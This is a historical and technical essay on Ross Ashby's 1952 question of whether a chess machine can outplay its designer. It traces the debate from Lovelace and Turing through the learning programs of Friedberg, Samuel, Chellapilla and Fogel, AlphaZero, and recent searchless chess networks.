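# Ashby's "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?" and machines that exceed their makers

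## The question Ashby asked and the belief it challenged

In 1952 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a chess-playing machine could outplay its designer. Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and chess gave him a clear example of the broader question of whether a machine can have better judgement than its maker could put into it. He answered that it can, provided it takes its ideas from a random source and keeps the ones that win.

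Ashby made the case twice that year. Peter Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) of his writings lists a fourteen-page paper, "Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?", in the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science, and a four-page contribution, "Mechanical Chess Player", in the transactions of the Ninth Macy Conference, held in March 1952. Mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and social scientists debated cybernetics at the Macy conferences, a series of American meetings, and the transactions include the audience's objections as well as Ashby's talk.

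### Outplaying and beating

At the conference, Ashby restricted his question to machines that look no further ahead than their designers. If the designer sees three moves ahead, the machine may see only three. This rules out every machine that wins by working through more positions than a person can. Such a machine beats its designer, but to outplay the designer in Ashby's sense, it must win by better judgement when both look equally far ahead.

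A simple position shows what the restriction takes away and what it leaves. White and Black each have a king, a queen and five pawns. White's queen can capture a black pawn that is guarded by a second black pawn. If a queen is worth nine points and a pawn one, each side starts with fourteen. A player who looks no further than the capture will count White as one point ahead, but Black can reply by taking the queen with the second pawn, which leaves White eight points behind. Working through the moves like this is look-ahead, which Ashby called "analysis". The score a player gives a position without looking any further ahead is a valuation; later writers say "evaluation function".

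Now suppose that White can look no further than the capture itself but uses a better valuation, which counts any queen attacked by a pawn as already lost. White scores the capture at minus eight and leaves the pawn alone. A player who looked equally far ahead but only counted pieces would blunder by taking the pawn, so White outplays that player in this position through better valuation alone.

Most positions are harder to score. Often no capture is in prospect within three moves and every line of play leaves material even, so the player has to decide whether a rook on an open file is worth more than a safer king. Someone has to set the weights for such factors. If the designer sets them, a machine that looks as far ahead as the designer will choose the moves the designer would have chosen when playing carefully. To play better, it would need better weights than the designer can supply.

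The three-move restriction is an idealisation. A programmer can impose it exactly on a machine, but it describes human players only roughly. People don't examine every line to a fixed depth; they follow a few promising ones a long way and never notice the rest. Still, the restriction isolates the question Ashby wanted to ask.

Other people had already imagined a machine that beats its designer. In *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, described how a computer might play chess fairly well. In a passage that Scientific American reprinted as *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950), he acknowledged that "the machine might well defeat the program designer", and added that a designer who was annoyed enough could easily weaken its play.

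Such a defeat is easy to explain. A program that looks ahead and then applies its designer's valuation chooses moves the designer could work out by hand, though far more slowly and with some mistakes. The designer could also easily weaken the program by rewriting it to look fewer moves ahead. Ashby's restriction imposes that handicap before the game begins, which removes the machine's advantage in calculation. He asked whether the machine could have any other advantage, so a win for a program like Shannon's would not have answered his question.

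In 1950, F. L. Stumpers and Max Euwe, a mathematician and former world chess champion, doubted that the machine Shannon proposed would play better than an average club player. Stumpers reported their conversation in the *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*. Another speaker thought Shannon's purpose was to show on paper that a machine could simulate a process people think of as "brainy", and did not think this was a reason to build one. A machine no better than an average club player could still beat its designer, as Shannon imagined, because many designers play worse than that.

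### Lovelace's objection and Turing's replies

Ashby challenged Lovelace's objection, the belief that a machine originates nothing and does only what its makers know how to order it to do. This belief is much older than chess programs. Ada Lovelace gave it its best-known form in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, the general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view, it could follow a piece of mathematics but could not anticipate a mathematical truth, and its purpose was to help people use what they already knew.

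Lovelace conceded more to machines than that summary suggests. She pointed out that the engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out, as long as the series of operations was known. One of her examples was the motion of the moon. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for the disturbances of its orbit, but when she compared their results, fourteen coefficients differed in sign and only 101 agreed exactly in sign and amount. She blamed most of the disagreement on errors of computation, which the engine would remove entirely.

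So she accepted that a machine could surpass people in speed and accuracy, which in chess would mean beating its maker, but she denied that the engine could find the operations for itself. She even considered inventing laws arbitrarily and setting the engine to work on them, but thought the results would hardly ever rank above "a kind of philosophical amusement". Her scheme lacked a test to sort useful results from useless ones, which Ashby's would have.

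On a narrow reading, the objection means that a machine carries out its program. That is true but compatible with Ashby's argument, since a program can instruct the machine to revise its own valuations. On a broad reading, it means that the machine's play can be no better than the ideas its designer gave it. Only the broad reading conflicts with Ashby's argument, and Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named cybernetics, also rejected it in 1960.

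Two years before Ashby's talk, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) had answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He began with the evidence available to her, citing the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had written in 1949 that the machines of Lovelace's time did not seem capable of learning, but that this left open whether someone could build one that was. Turing agreed, and added that the Analytical Engine was a universal digital computer, which with suitable programming can imitate any other machine of its general type. If any machine of that type can learn, then the engine could have learned too, given enough storage and speed.

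He then took up two variants of the objection. The first was that a machine never does anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain of having done so either, because a person's original work may have grown out of what they were taught. The second was that a machine never takes us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated in a hurry and expected the wrong result. He thought people who deny this assume that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences. Elsewhere in the paper he described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a number it had not yet received.

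The reply about surprise is a good answer to people who think that working out consequences adds nothing. It does little to answer Ashby's question, because surprise depends on what the observer has failed to work out. A program that looks four moves ahead will often surprise an author who looks two moves ahead, even while using the author's own way of valuing positions. The Manchester program was unpredictable to an outsider even though it had no judgement at all.

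Turing came closer to Ashby when he discussed learning. He proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He did not expect the first child machine to be good, so the experimenter would try one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement as natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who traces a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it.

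That is an advantage if the aim is to get a thinking machine soon, but a drawback for Ashby's purpose, since the experimenter's intelligence remains part of the process and a sceptic can credit the pupil's success to the teacher. Turing's remark about rewards and punishments helps Ashby more. If a teacher can communicate only through them, Turing wrote, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed the number applied. A teacher who reports only whether each game was won or lost therefore passes on very little, and does not have to play well to do it.

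### From the homeostat to chess

Ashby came to the problem from medicine. According to his daughter Jill's *Biography* on ashby.info, he worked as a psychiatrist at a mental hospital in Hertfordshire from 1930, then as a pathologist at another in Northampton. In 1947 he moved to Barnwood House, a private mental hospital near Gloucester, to investigate the enzymes involved in electroconvulsive therapy. He pursued his own research in a private journal, which he had started in 1928 to find out how the nervous system comes by its orderly patterns. In March 1948 he and his assistant Denis Bannister got the homeostat working, a machine they had built in their spare time from four former Royal Air Force bomb control units. Greif (2018), in *The Action of the Brain*, explains how it adapted. When a disturbance pushed the machine's variables past a threshold, switching devices put it into a new internal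 state at random. If that state was unstable in the current surroundings, the machine switched again until it reached a stable one. Ashby took the scheme from Darwin, with random switching in place of variation and the environment doing the selecting.

Ashby had built the homeostat without choosing the state in which it came to rest. He did not need to know which arrangement would work, because he had built the machine to keep moving until it reached one that did. This partly counters the broad reading of Lovelace's objection, but stability is a low standard, and nobody would say that the homeostat showed better judgement than Ashby. Chess is a higher standard because the machine has to beat an opponent, and everybody accepts the result as a measure of skill.

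Turing had seen as early as 1946 that the method did not need special hardware. In a letter to Ashby, which Greif quotes, he wrote that a digital computer could "try out variations of behaviour and accept or reject them". He advised Ashby to simulate his machine instead of building it, using the ACE, the computer Turing was then designing.

Ashby had turned to chess by 1951. He indexed his journal by keyword, and the *Chess* page of ashby.info has an entry for that year on "how to play super chess". A later entry, on chess "super" moves, is on the same pages as a note on the variety that the homeostat's switches could supply. Within a few more pages he had listed both chess and evolution under the heading "information amplifier" and noted that eliminating wrong moves at chess "may eliminate too much". These are only headings, but they place chess, the homeostat and evolution side by side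 months before he travelled to the United States.

Ashby demonstrated the homeostat at the same Macy conference. The *Biography* quotes two later researchers, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Inman Harvey, who describe the audience as sceptical, as though he were showing them a sleight of hand. Learning and adaptation seemed to the audience far too complex to come from random, undirected mechanisms. He was asking the same people to accept a much stronger claim about the chess-player.

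To make the idea less strange, Ashby compared the designer to a father who plays chess badly and wants his son to become world champion. If the boy learns only his father's ideas, he will play like his father. But the ambition is not absurd, because the father can also teach him the rules, find him games, and let him learn from his wins and losses. For that the father has to recognise checkmate, which is much easier than knowing how to force it against a strong opponent.

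The comparison shows that a bad player can sensibly set out to produce a good one, but not that the pupil could be a machine. A boy who becomes champion has read books, watched masters and lost to better players, and a defender of Lovelace can reply that the boy's better ideas came from them. A machine alone with its designer has no such teachers, so Ashby had to name another source for ideas that the designer did not have.

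## Ashby's argument from random variation and selection

At the Macy conference, Ashby proposed a Geiger counter as the source of randomness. The counter clicks when it detects a particle from a radioactive substance, and nobody can predict when the next click will come. Ashby wanted to turn the clicks into random numbers and build the machine's ideas about chess from them.

### How the machine would learn

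The machine first forms what Ashby called a transformation of the position, then gives the result a valuation. In his examples, a transformation amounts to a rule of play. One set of random numbers might make the machine count the squares around the enemy king that its own pieces attack and score three points for each. Another might make it count its pawns on the left half of the board and subtract a point for each. Nobody checks these rules before the machine uses them, and most will be useless or harmful.

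The machine then plays a whole game by the rules it has drawn, looking no further ahead than its designer can. If it wins, it keeps the transformations and valuations it used. If it loses, it breaks them up, draws new ones and plays again. The homeostat uses the same procedure, except that its test is stability rather than winning.

Ashby needed three things to be true for this to produce a machine that outplays its designer. The designer's own rules must exclude the best moves, since otherwise the designer could write down a champion's rules. The random source must exclude nothing, so that good rules will eventually turn up. The results of games must be enough to identify the good rules, without help from anyone who already knows them. At the conference, the engineers Jerome Wiesner and Julian Bigelow questioned Ashby's claims about the designer and about chance.

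### What the designer's rules leave out

Wiesner objected that a mediocre player's rules need not exclude the great move. Ashby conceded the point, replying, "Not rigorously." A player who knows nothing of deep strategy still recaptures when the opponent takes a piece, and a master would often do the same. A player following crude rules may even make a brilliant sacrifice for the wrong reasons.

The concession weakens Ashby's argument only slightly, because a strong player has to find good moves consistently. Suppose mediocre rules pick the best move four times out of five. If each choice is independent, they will pick the best move forty times in a row in about one game in 7,500. So rules can allow any great move and still keep the machine at roughly its designer's level. Ashby needs only the weaker claim that there are better rules than those the designer would have written.

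Bigelow disputed Ashby's distinction between strategy and look-ahead. He argued that strategy is only summarised analysis, so limiting one limits the other. For example, players gave the queen a high value, nine points, because the side with an extra queen nearly always wins. Anyone who could work out every line to checkmate would not need that number. On this view, a machine limited to looking three moves ahead will have a correspondingly shallow strategy.

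Ashby answered with advice about bishops and pawns from José Raúl Capablanca, the Cuban world champion of the 1920s. A bishop always stays on squares of one colour, so a player usually does well to put pawns on the other colour, where they won't block it. A player who sees only one move ahead can follow that advice, and it may help thirty moves later.

Bigelow was still right that somebody had to play or study a great many games before anyone could state such advice. But Ashby's restriction applies only to the analysis a player does during a game, so the machine can still store the lessons of earlier games in its valuations. A critic could reply that such a machine has merely done its analysis in advance, but so had Capablanca, and people don't usually think he lacked judgement.

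### Whether the source has to be random

Wiesner also doubted that the machine needed chance, since it could do as well by working through the possible rules in order. Bigelow added that randomness contributes no information.

The Geiger counter in Ashby's argument supplies variety, his measure of how many distinct possibilities a source can offer. He often expressed variety as a logarithm in bits, where one bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely outcomes occurred. A die has a variety of six, or about 2.6 bits. The counter's numbers can specify any rule the machine can represent, but because they carry no information about chess, they are no more likely to specify a good rule than a bad one of the same length.

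Four years later, Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, explained randomness in a way that supports Wiesner. Whether a factor counts as random depends on its relation to the system under study, not on its own nature. The digits of π are completely determined, but a block of a thousand of them might serve as random numbers in an agricultural experiment because they are probably uncorrelated with the peculiarities of the plots. Yesterday's price of a gold share would also work in an experiment on a rat in a maze, but not in one on the financial system.

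By that standard, a count through all the possible rules is as good a source as the Geiger counter, provided the designer has not removed the ones that look silly. Random draws have a practical advantage when the list is too long to finish, because they sample the whole range from the start. A machine that counts like a car's mileometer changes the last digit first and may never reach the first one. But a programmer can also write an orderly scheme that spreads its trials across the range. The source has to be free of the designer's judgement, and randomness is one convenient way to achieve that.

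A random source can produce any rule that the machine can represent, but no others, and the designer decides which rules those are. If no transformation can take account of the colour of a square, the machine will never find Capablanca's advice, however long the counter runs. The designer can widen the range by letting the machine combine simple features freely. The designer doesn't need to know which combinations matter, but a wider range takes longer to search.

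### How many results the machine needs

Suppose a valuation adds up twenty factors, such as material and king safety, and gives each factor one of sixteen possible weights. Choosing one of sixteen weights takes four bits, so choosing all twenty takes 80 bits, which means there are 2⁸⁰ possible settings. Suppose also that only one setting is good enough to outplay the designer. If every game ends in a win or a loss, its result supplies at most one bit. A machine that learns only from results therefore needs at least 80 games to find the setting.

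A result provides a full bit only when a win and a loss are equally likely. If the machine loses nineteen games in twenty, another loss provides little information. Each result then provides about 0.29 bits on average, and the minimum rises to about 280 games.

Ashby set his readers a similar exercise with a pack of cards. Finding one particular card among 52 takes 5.7 bits of information, but turning over the first card supplies only about 0.14 bits on average, because it is unlikely to be the right one. Going through the pack in order takes 26 or 27 draws on average, while putting each wrong card back and shuffling takes 52, because some draws repeat cards already ruled out.

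Guessing the whole chess setting blindly is the same kind of search with far more possibilities. It takes about 2⁸⁰ tries on average, which is 1.2 × 10²⁴, or half that if the machine never repeats a guess. At a million games a second, the search with repeats would last about 38 billion years. In a later essay on building an "intelligence-amplifier", which TIME's *Science* column quoted, Ashby repeated the old remark that "any random sequence, if long enough, will contain all the answers". This is true, but a random search over even twenty weights can take longer than the age of the universe.

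In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby illustrated how much the method of search matters by imagining a search for one particular atom among the roughly 10⁷³ in the visible universe. Testing a million atoms a second would take a number of centuries too long to write across the page. Someone who could repeatedly ask which half of the remaining atoms contained the right one would find it in just over four minutes, at one question a second. The minimum of 80 chess results likewise assumes that each result eliminates half of the remaining settings.

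A chess machine can't find the best of the 2⁸⁰ settings by repeatedly halving them, because no single game shows which half contains it. But if the machine can test each weight separately, it can do nearly as well. It tries all sixteen levels of one weight while holding the other nineteen fixed, keeps the best level, and moves on to the next weight. This takes 20 × 16 = 320 tries.

Ashby called a system reducible if its parts work independently, so that a designer can set them one at a time. In his example, a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values, has about 10⁷⁰ settings, but 1,250 trials are enough if each input affects only its own part. He thought reducibility was so common that people take it for granted. Without it, he wrote, turning a page of his book might change the lights and start the table moving.

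Chess is only partly reducible, because the best level for one weight can depend on another. For example, the right penalty for an exposed king depends on how highly the machine values attacking pieces. The machine may therefore have to go through all twenty weights several times. A single game is also poor evidence about a single weight. If a better level raises the machine's winning rate from 50 to 55 per cent, the difference reaches twice the standard error only after about 400 games. At 400 games a try, 320 tries take 128,000 games, which is too many to play by hand but feasible for a fast computer.

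Ashby returned to the speed of search several times in his private journal. In 1953 he noted in *Volume 18 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* that a brain can do no better than search at random in an environment without constraints, meaning regularities that rule some possibilities out. In a 1961 entry listed in the index on ashby.info, he observed that knowing the goal, and especially intermediate goals, can cut search time "fabulously".

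The more a designer helps the machine, the more it depends on the designer's judgement. For example, a designer can tell it that winning a piece, an obvious intermediate goal in chess, is good, but in some positions that valuation is mistaken. Similarly, a designer who rules out half the levels of each weight supplies 20 of the 80 bits, leaving 60 to come from the results. This saves an enormous amount of blind searching if the designer is right, but otherwise puts the best setting out of reach.

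### Natural selection and amplified selection

Evolution, Ashby's model for the homeostat, works under similar conditions. Eyes evolved through many small improvements, not one lucky mutation. Each improvement gave some advantage, and later ones built on it. Ashby's chess machine could improve in the same way if slightly better rules win slightly more games. They would not do so against a grandmaster, because the machine would lose every game whether its rules were bad or mediocre, so a weak designer is a more useful opponent at the beginning.

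Ashby used natural selection to explain where the first good regulator came from, if only a good regulator can build another. By a regulator he meant anything that keeps a system in a desired condition despite disturbances. He argued that selection has favoured regulators throughout the earth's long history. Some of them now build others, and the maker's capacity does not limit the capacity of what it makes. Genes, for example, form a brain that learns from its surroundings and becomes better than the genes could have specified in detail.

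Ashby was tired of hearing people deny that a machine could select anything. In a passage reproduced on Principia Cybernetica Web, he replied that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection". In this sense, a ball that rolls into a hollow selects the hollow. The notes on bactra.org, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, call a similar statement of his an overstatement, because some chaotic systems never settle. The chess machine needs only a part that prevents the rules from settling until they win, so it doesn't depend on the general claim.

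Ashby compared selection with power to explain how a machine could end up with more than its maker put in. A crane driver can lift a locomotive by moving a lever because fuel supplies the energy. Ashby called this supplementation, and joked that the basic amplifier is a boy whose father lifts heavy things for him.

Ashby's example of selection was a water bath that needs 36,500 temperature corrections a year, each a one-bit choice between warmer and cooler. If the owner can make a thermostat using 1,000 bits of selection, the thermostat then supplies 36,500 bits over the year, an amplification of about 36 times. The thermostat gets the rest of its information from the bath, so the owner does not have to read the temperature and pass it on. Similarly, a chess machine's designer can choose a learning procedure and let the games determine the weights.

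Ashby was not always sure that this should be called amplification. In his journal he wrote that the homeostat does not amplify, and in 1954 he wrote that it does. In the book he accepted both views. The engineer who designs a crane knows that it creates no power, but to the person loading a ship the amplification is real. A defender of Lovelace could agree with the engineer and say that the chess machine originates nothing, since its variety comes from the counter and its selection from the games. Ashby could accept that description, but the machine would still have better valuations than its designer had, which the broad reading of Lovelace's objection rules out.

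### The limit on people and machines

In *What is an intelligent machine?*, a paper for a computer conference in Los Angeles, Ashby (1961) set a limit on what any such process can achieve. He identified intelligence with the power of appropriate selection, and held that selection can do better than chance only if information has been received and processed. He wrote that machines can be as intelligent as we please, but that neither their intelligence nor ours can exceed the power to receive and process information.

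This incorporates Bigelow's objection into Ashby's own theory. The random source supplies candidates, and all the skill has to come from elsewhere. If a machine starts with no knowledge of the right weights and learns only from wins and losses, fifty games cannot give it 80 bits about them, however ingenious its program. A person in the same position could do no better. Human players can learn as much from fewer games because they also study their opponents' moves, which can supply far more than one bit a game, and because they start with knowledge from books and teachers.

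Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification* describes Ashby's scheme as two systems that exchange information. One generates possible courses of action, and the other selects among them by a criterion from outside. The designer still has to choose that criterion and build the machine, but need not know the full range of possibilities. Krippendorff's example is a chess computer that considers more alternatives and decides faster than its programmer. In Ashby's terms, these advantages would help it beat the programmer but not necessarily outplay that person.

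In chess, the designer only has to recognise checkmate to supply the criterion for selection, like the father in Ashby's comparison. Few other activities have such a clear definition of success, and a machine will select by its designer's test even when that test is badly stated.

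## Programs that outplayed the people who wrote them

Ashby had no chess machine to show the Macy audience, so he could not prove that a machine could learn from the results of games alone. Within seven years, two people at IBM had tried this kind of learning on computers. Richard Friedberg's machine altered programs at random and learned more slowly than pure guessing would have. Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that was soon beating him.

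### Friedberg's random programs

Friedberg, a Harvard medical student, ran his tests at IBM's research centre in Poughkeepsie in the summer of 1957. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he used an IBM 704 to simulate a small imaginary computer named Herman, a "teacher" and a "learner". The learner gave Herman a random program of 64 instructions, Herman ran it, and the teacher checked the answer. In one typical task, Herman had to output a 1 only if two input bits were both 1.

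Ashby's chess machine would break up all its rules after a loss. Friedberg's learner kept most of its program and scored each instruction separately. Friedberg wanted it to favour the instruction most often associated with success at each location in the program. This should have been an improvement, because the learner could accumulate experience from one attempt to the next.

Marvin Minsky (1961) reported in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* that in practice the machine solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have taken if a completely new program were drawn for each attempt.

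The learner did poorly partly because it changed one instruction at a time. If a program fails, a copy with one different instruction will usually fail too, often with the same wrong answers. The learner therefore spent most of its time on near-copies of failed programs, whereas random draws would have given it an unrelated program each time.

Minsky put more weight on the problem of assigning credit. An instruction that stores a bit in some location is useful only if a later instruction reads that bit, so its past successes are a poor guide to its value in a different program. In Ashby's terms, a program is not reducible, because its instructions depend on one another too closely.

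In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) improved the method and compared machines with and without scoring of individual instructions. They concluded that such scoring can help. Minsky disagreed, because the improved machine was still slightly worse at finding a working program than drawing programs at random, and each improvement might have helped only by making the search take larger, more random steps. The comparison does suggest that scoring was better than no scoring in that machine.

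The researchers had their clearest success when they split a problem into parts and solved them in order of difficulty, a method that involved no reinforcement. Friedberg had told The Harvard Crimson that the machine succeeded, "but I am not satisfied by the way it came about".

The experiment counts against the idea that random variation and a test of success are enough alone. Herman could represent a correct program, and the teacher could recognise a correct answer, but the learner had no good way to find such a program. Minsky thought that a machine would handle hard problems only if it met easier ones first and could build on their solutions, unless it was given advanced resources at the start or could explore on the scale of organic evolution.

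### Samuel's checkers program

The credit problem is severe in chess and checkers, because a single result has to be used to judge dozens of moves. Minsky quoted Allen Newell, another early researcher in artificial intelligence, who thought it "extremely doubtful" that wins, losses and draws contain enough information for any learning in the time available. Samuel avoided this problem by giving his program something to learn from at every move.

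His 1959 program looked ahead at least three moves, counting each side's move separately, and followed exchanges of pieces further, up to a limit of twenty. It scored each final position and worked backwards, assuming that it would choose the highest-scoring move at its own turns and that its opponent would choose the lowest. Programmers call this procedure minimax.

The score was a weighted sum of features of the position. Samuel decided that having more pieces than the opponent was good, and he valued kings and ordinary pieces in the ratio three to two. He pointed out that if the sign of the piece count were reversed, the program would learn to play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, better and better. The other features included mobility, control of the centre and how far the pieces had advanced. He listed 38 in all, and the program used 16 at a time, replacing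 the least useful ones with others from the list. He did not tell the program how much these features mattered, or whether each was good or bad.

The program learned the weights by comparing two scores for the same position, one from the weighted sum alone and one from looking ahead. If the sum gave a position four points but looking ahead gave it minus two, the sum was six points too high, so features that counted in the position's favour should have counted for less. The program tracked which features tended to go with overestimates and which with underestimates, and adjusted their weights accordingly. Unlike Ashby's machine, it could learn before the game ended.

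The program also played against itself. One copy, Alpha, revised its weights during play while another, Beta, kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta was given Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, the program set the weight of Alpha's most important feature to zero to get it out of a bad set of weights. This was a little like the homeostat's random switching, except that the program chose which weight to change by a fixed rule.

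Samuel reported that the program could learn to play better than its author in eight or ten hours of machine play. Burck (1964) wrote in a Fortune article, *Will the computer outwit man?*, that the program consistently beat Samuel. This refutes the claim that a program can't play better than its programmer. But nobody had limited the program to Samuel's own look-ahead, so its wins do not show that it outplayed him in Ashby's sense. Samuel did not think it had, and told Burck that it won through memory, accuracy and speed, which let it make a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years.

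Bigelow's claim that strategy is only summarised analysis was literally true of the program's other method of learning. The program stored positions from earlier games with the scores it had calculated for them. If it looked three moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score already came from looking three moves further, it had in effect looked six moves ahead. It could then store the new score and later reach nine. The learned weights were also summaries, since the program adjusted them to agree with its look-ahead, but they applied even to positions it had never encountered.

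The program's record against strong players was mixed. In 1962 Robert Nealey of Connecticut lost a widely reported game to it. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games he played against it by mail and drew one hurried game over the board. Samuel added in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, had recently beaten it twice.

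By then the program had become much better at looking ahead, mainly through alpha-beta pruning. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative, it skips the other replies to that move. Samuel calculated that, with eight possible moves in every position and an ideal order of search, the program could look about ten moves ahead in five minutes by scoring 66,000 positions. Without pruning, the same search would have taken more than a thousand hours.

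Samuel had made no progress on the first defect he listed in the program, its inability to invent new features. The program could discover that a feature mattered more than he had thought, but only if people had already listed that feature. Samuel described himself as "not a very good checker player", and the experts he consulted, some of the best in the world, could not put most of what they knew into words.

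### Checkers by evolution

Kumar Chellapilla and David Fogel (2001) removed most of the list in *Evolving an Expert Checkers Playing Program Without Using Human Expertise*. They used a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable weights, to evaluate positions. They gave it the location of every piece, grouped into overlapping squares of the board, and the difference in the number of pieces, but no information about mobility or the centre.

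They began with fifteen networks with random weights. Each produced one offspring, a copy with small random changes to its weights, and each of the thirty then played five games against opponents drawn from the group. A network scored one point for a win, zero for a draw, and minus two for a loss. The fifteen with the most points survived to produce the next generation. Survival depended only on a network's total score, so the procedure did not identify its good moves, or even the games in which it had made them.

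This is very close to what Ashby proposed, and to what Newell had thought extremely doubtful. It worked after 840 generations and about 126,000 games, which took roughly six months on an ordinary computer. The best network then played 165 games against people on a gaming website and earned a rating of about 2,046. That rating put it in the expert class, one level below master, and ahead of more than 99 per cent of the site's registered players.

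Friedberg's machine had also started at random and was told only whether it had succeeded. A likely reason for the difference is that a small change to a network's weights usually changes its play only slightly, while a small change to a computer program may do nothing or stop it from working. A slightly better network wins slightly more points, and its offspring can improve on it.

The games against people do not show how much of this was judgement, because the program usually looked several moves ahead and nobody measured how far its opponents looked. Chellapilla and Fogel ran a better test by matching the network against a program that valued positions only by counting pieces. The network played better both when the programs looked equally far ahead and when they had equal computing time. The piece count was almost the only knowledge of checkers the designers had put into the valuation,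 so the network had outplayed the valuation they gave it. The match did not test whether it would also have outplayed Chellapilla and Fogel themselves at equal look-ahead.

### AlphaZero

Most chess programmers took another route. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, describes how minimax and fast, deep search came to dominate the field because they won tournaments, and argues that researchers learned little from them about intelligence in general. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which left no doubt that a chess machine could beat its designers. But Ashby had from the start excluded victories that came from deeper calculation.

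AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, returned to learning from games. David Silver and colleagues gave it the rules, a neural network with random weights, and a search procedure (*A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go Through Self-Play*, 2018). It used no human games and no human valuations, such as a set value for the queen.

The network takes a position and produces two things: a probability for each legal move, p, and a prediction of the result, v. During self-play, the program uses both to guide its search, which examines promising moves more often than others. The search ends with a revised set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's first guess. When the game is over, the program also has the actual result, z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

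(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty for large weights. The first part is the error in predicting the result, and the second becomes smaller as the network's probabilities approach those of the search.

AlphaZero calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error and changes millions of weights at once, whereas Ashby's procedure makes a random change and then tests whether it wins. Chance still matters in AlphaZero, because the network starts from random weights and the program adds random noise to its choice of moves in self-play so that it tries lines it would otherwise miss.

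AlphaZero surpassed Stockfish, then a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. After nine hours and 44 million training games, it played Stockfish a thousand times, winning 155 games and losing six. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, so its success did not come from examining more positions. Because the two programs ran on different hardware and searched differently, these figures do not measure judgement exactly.

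Its designers are another matter. No person examines 60,000 positions a second, so AlphaZero could have beaten them with quite ordinary judgement.

| Program | What the designers supplied | What varied | What did the selecting | Was look-ahead equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedberg's learner | An instruction set and a test of the answer | Instructions | Success on the task | Not applicable |
| Samuel's checkers program | 38 features and the value of pieces | Weights and choice of features | Look-ahead and self-play | No |
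| Chellapilla and Fogel's network | The piece count and a grouping of squares | Network weights | Total points from games | Yes, against a piece-counting program |
| AlphaZero | The rules, a network and a search procedure | Network weights | Results and its own search | No |

### Chess without search

A simple way to test how well a chess program evaluates positions is to switch off its search. Anian Ruoss, Grégoire Delétang and colleagues did this with AlphaZero's network in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024) and found it several hundred rating points weaker than with search. Much of AlphaZero's strength therefore came from looking ahead during the game.

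They also trained their own network to play without search. They took ten million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish score the legal moves in each position, which gave about 15 billion examples. The network learned to predict those scores and played the move with the highest prediction. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, a level typical of grandmasters.

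Human players look at least a few moves ahead even in fast games, so the network won with less look-ahead than its opponents. Two details weaken the result. Its rating against other programs was only 2,299, perhaps partly because people resign lost positions and programs play on. Also, when its five best moves all seemed almost certain to win, the researchers could let Stockfish choose among them, because a network without a plan may keep switching between winning moves and never finish the game.

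For Ashby's purposes, the larger difficulty is that Stockfish is far stronger than the network and produced its scores by searching. Like the boy who studies with masters, the network has better judgement than the people who made it, but a defender of Lovelace can say that this judgement came from Stockfish.

Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers (2024) came closer to answering that defender in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*. They trained their network on games that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, had played against itself. Without search, it matched the earlier network's strength with a small fraction of the computation. Its training used no human games or human valuations. Search still produced the games, so Bigelow could call the network's judgement summarised analysis, but the machine did that analysis itself before the game began, which Ashby's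 restriction allows.

### Better than every teacher

Edwin Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked in *Transcendence* whether a network could outplay the people it learned from when all of them were weak players. They trained networks to predict the next move in Lichess games by players below a certain rating. The network trained on players rated no higher than 1,000 played at about 1,500. It used no search, and its training included no reward for winning.

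A network trained on weak players' games can outplay them because the players make different mistakes. Suppose 40 per cent of them find the best move in some position and the rest divide equally among six bad ones, at 10 per cent each. A network that copies these proportions will play the best move 40 per cent of the time, no better than the players it learned from. A network that always plays the most common move will play the best move every time.

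Programmers control this with a setting called temperature. At temperature τ, the network raises each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the best move in the example rises from 40 to about 73 per cent, and at 0.25 to about 98 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that their networks surpassed their teachers only at low temperatures.

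The method fails when the teachers share a mistake. If 60 per cent of players fall for the same trap, lowering the temperature makes the network fall for it every time. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 also failed to surpass them, which the researchers attributed to a lack of diversity in the games. In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Natalie Abreu and colleagues distinguished this removal of errors from two other ways to surpass the teachers: choosing the right expert for each question, and combining what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could.

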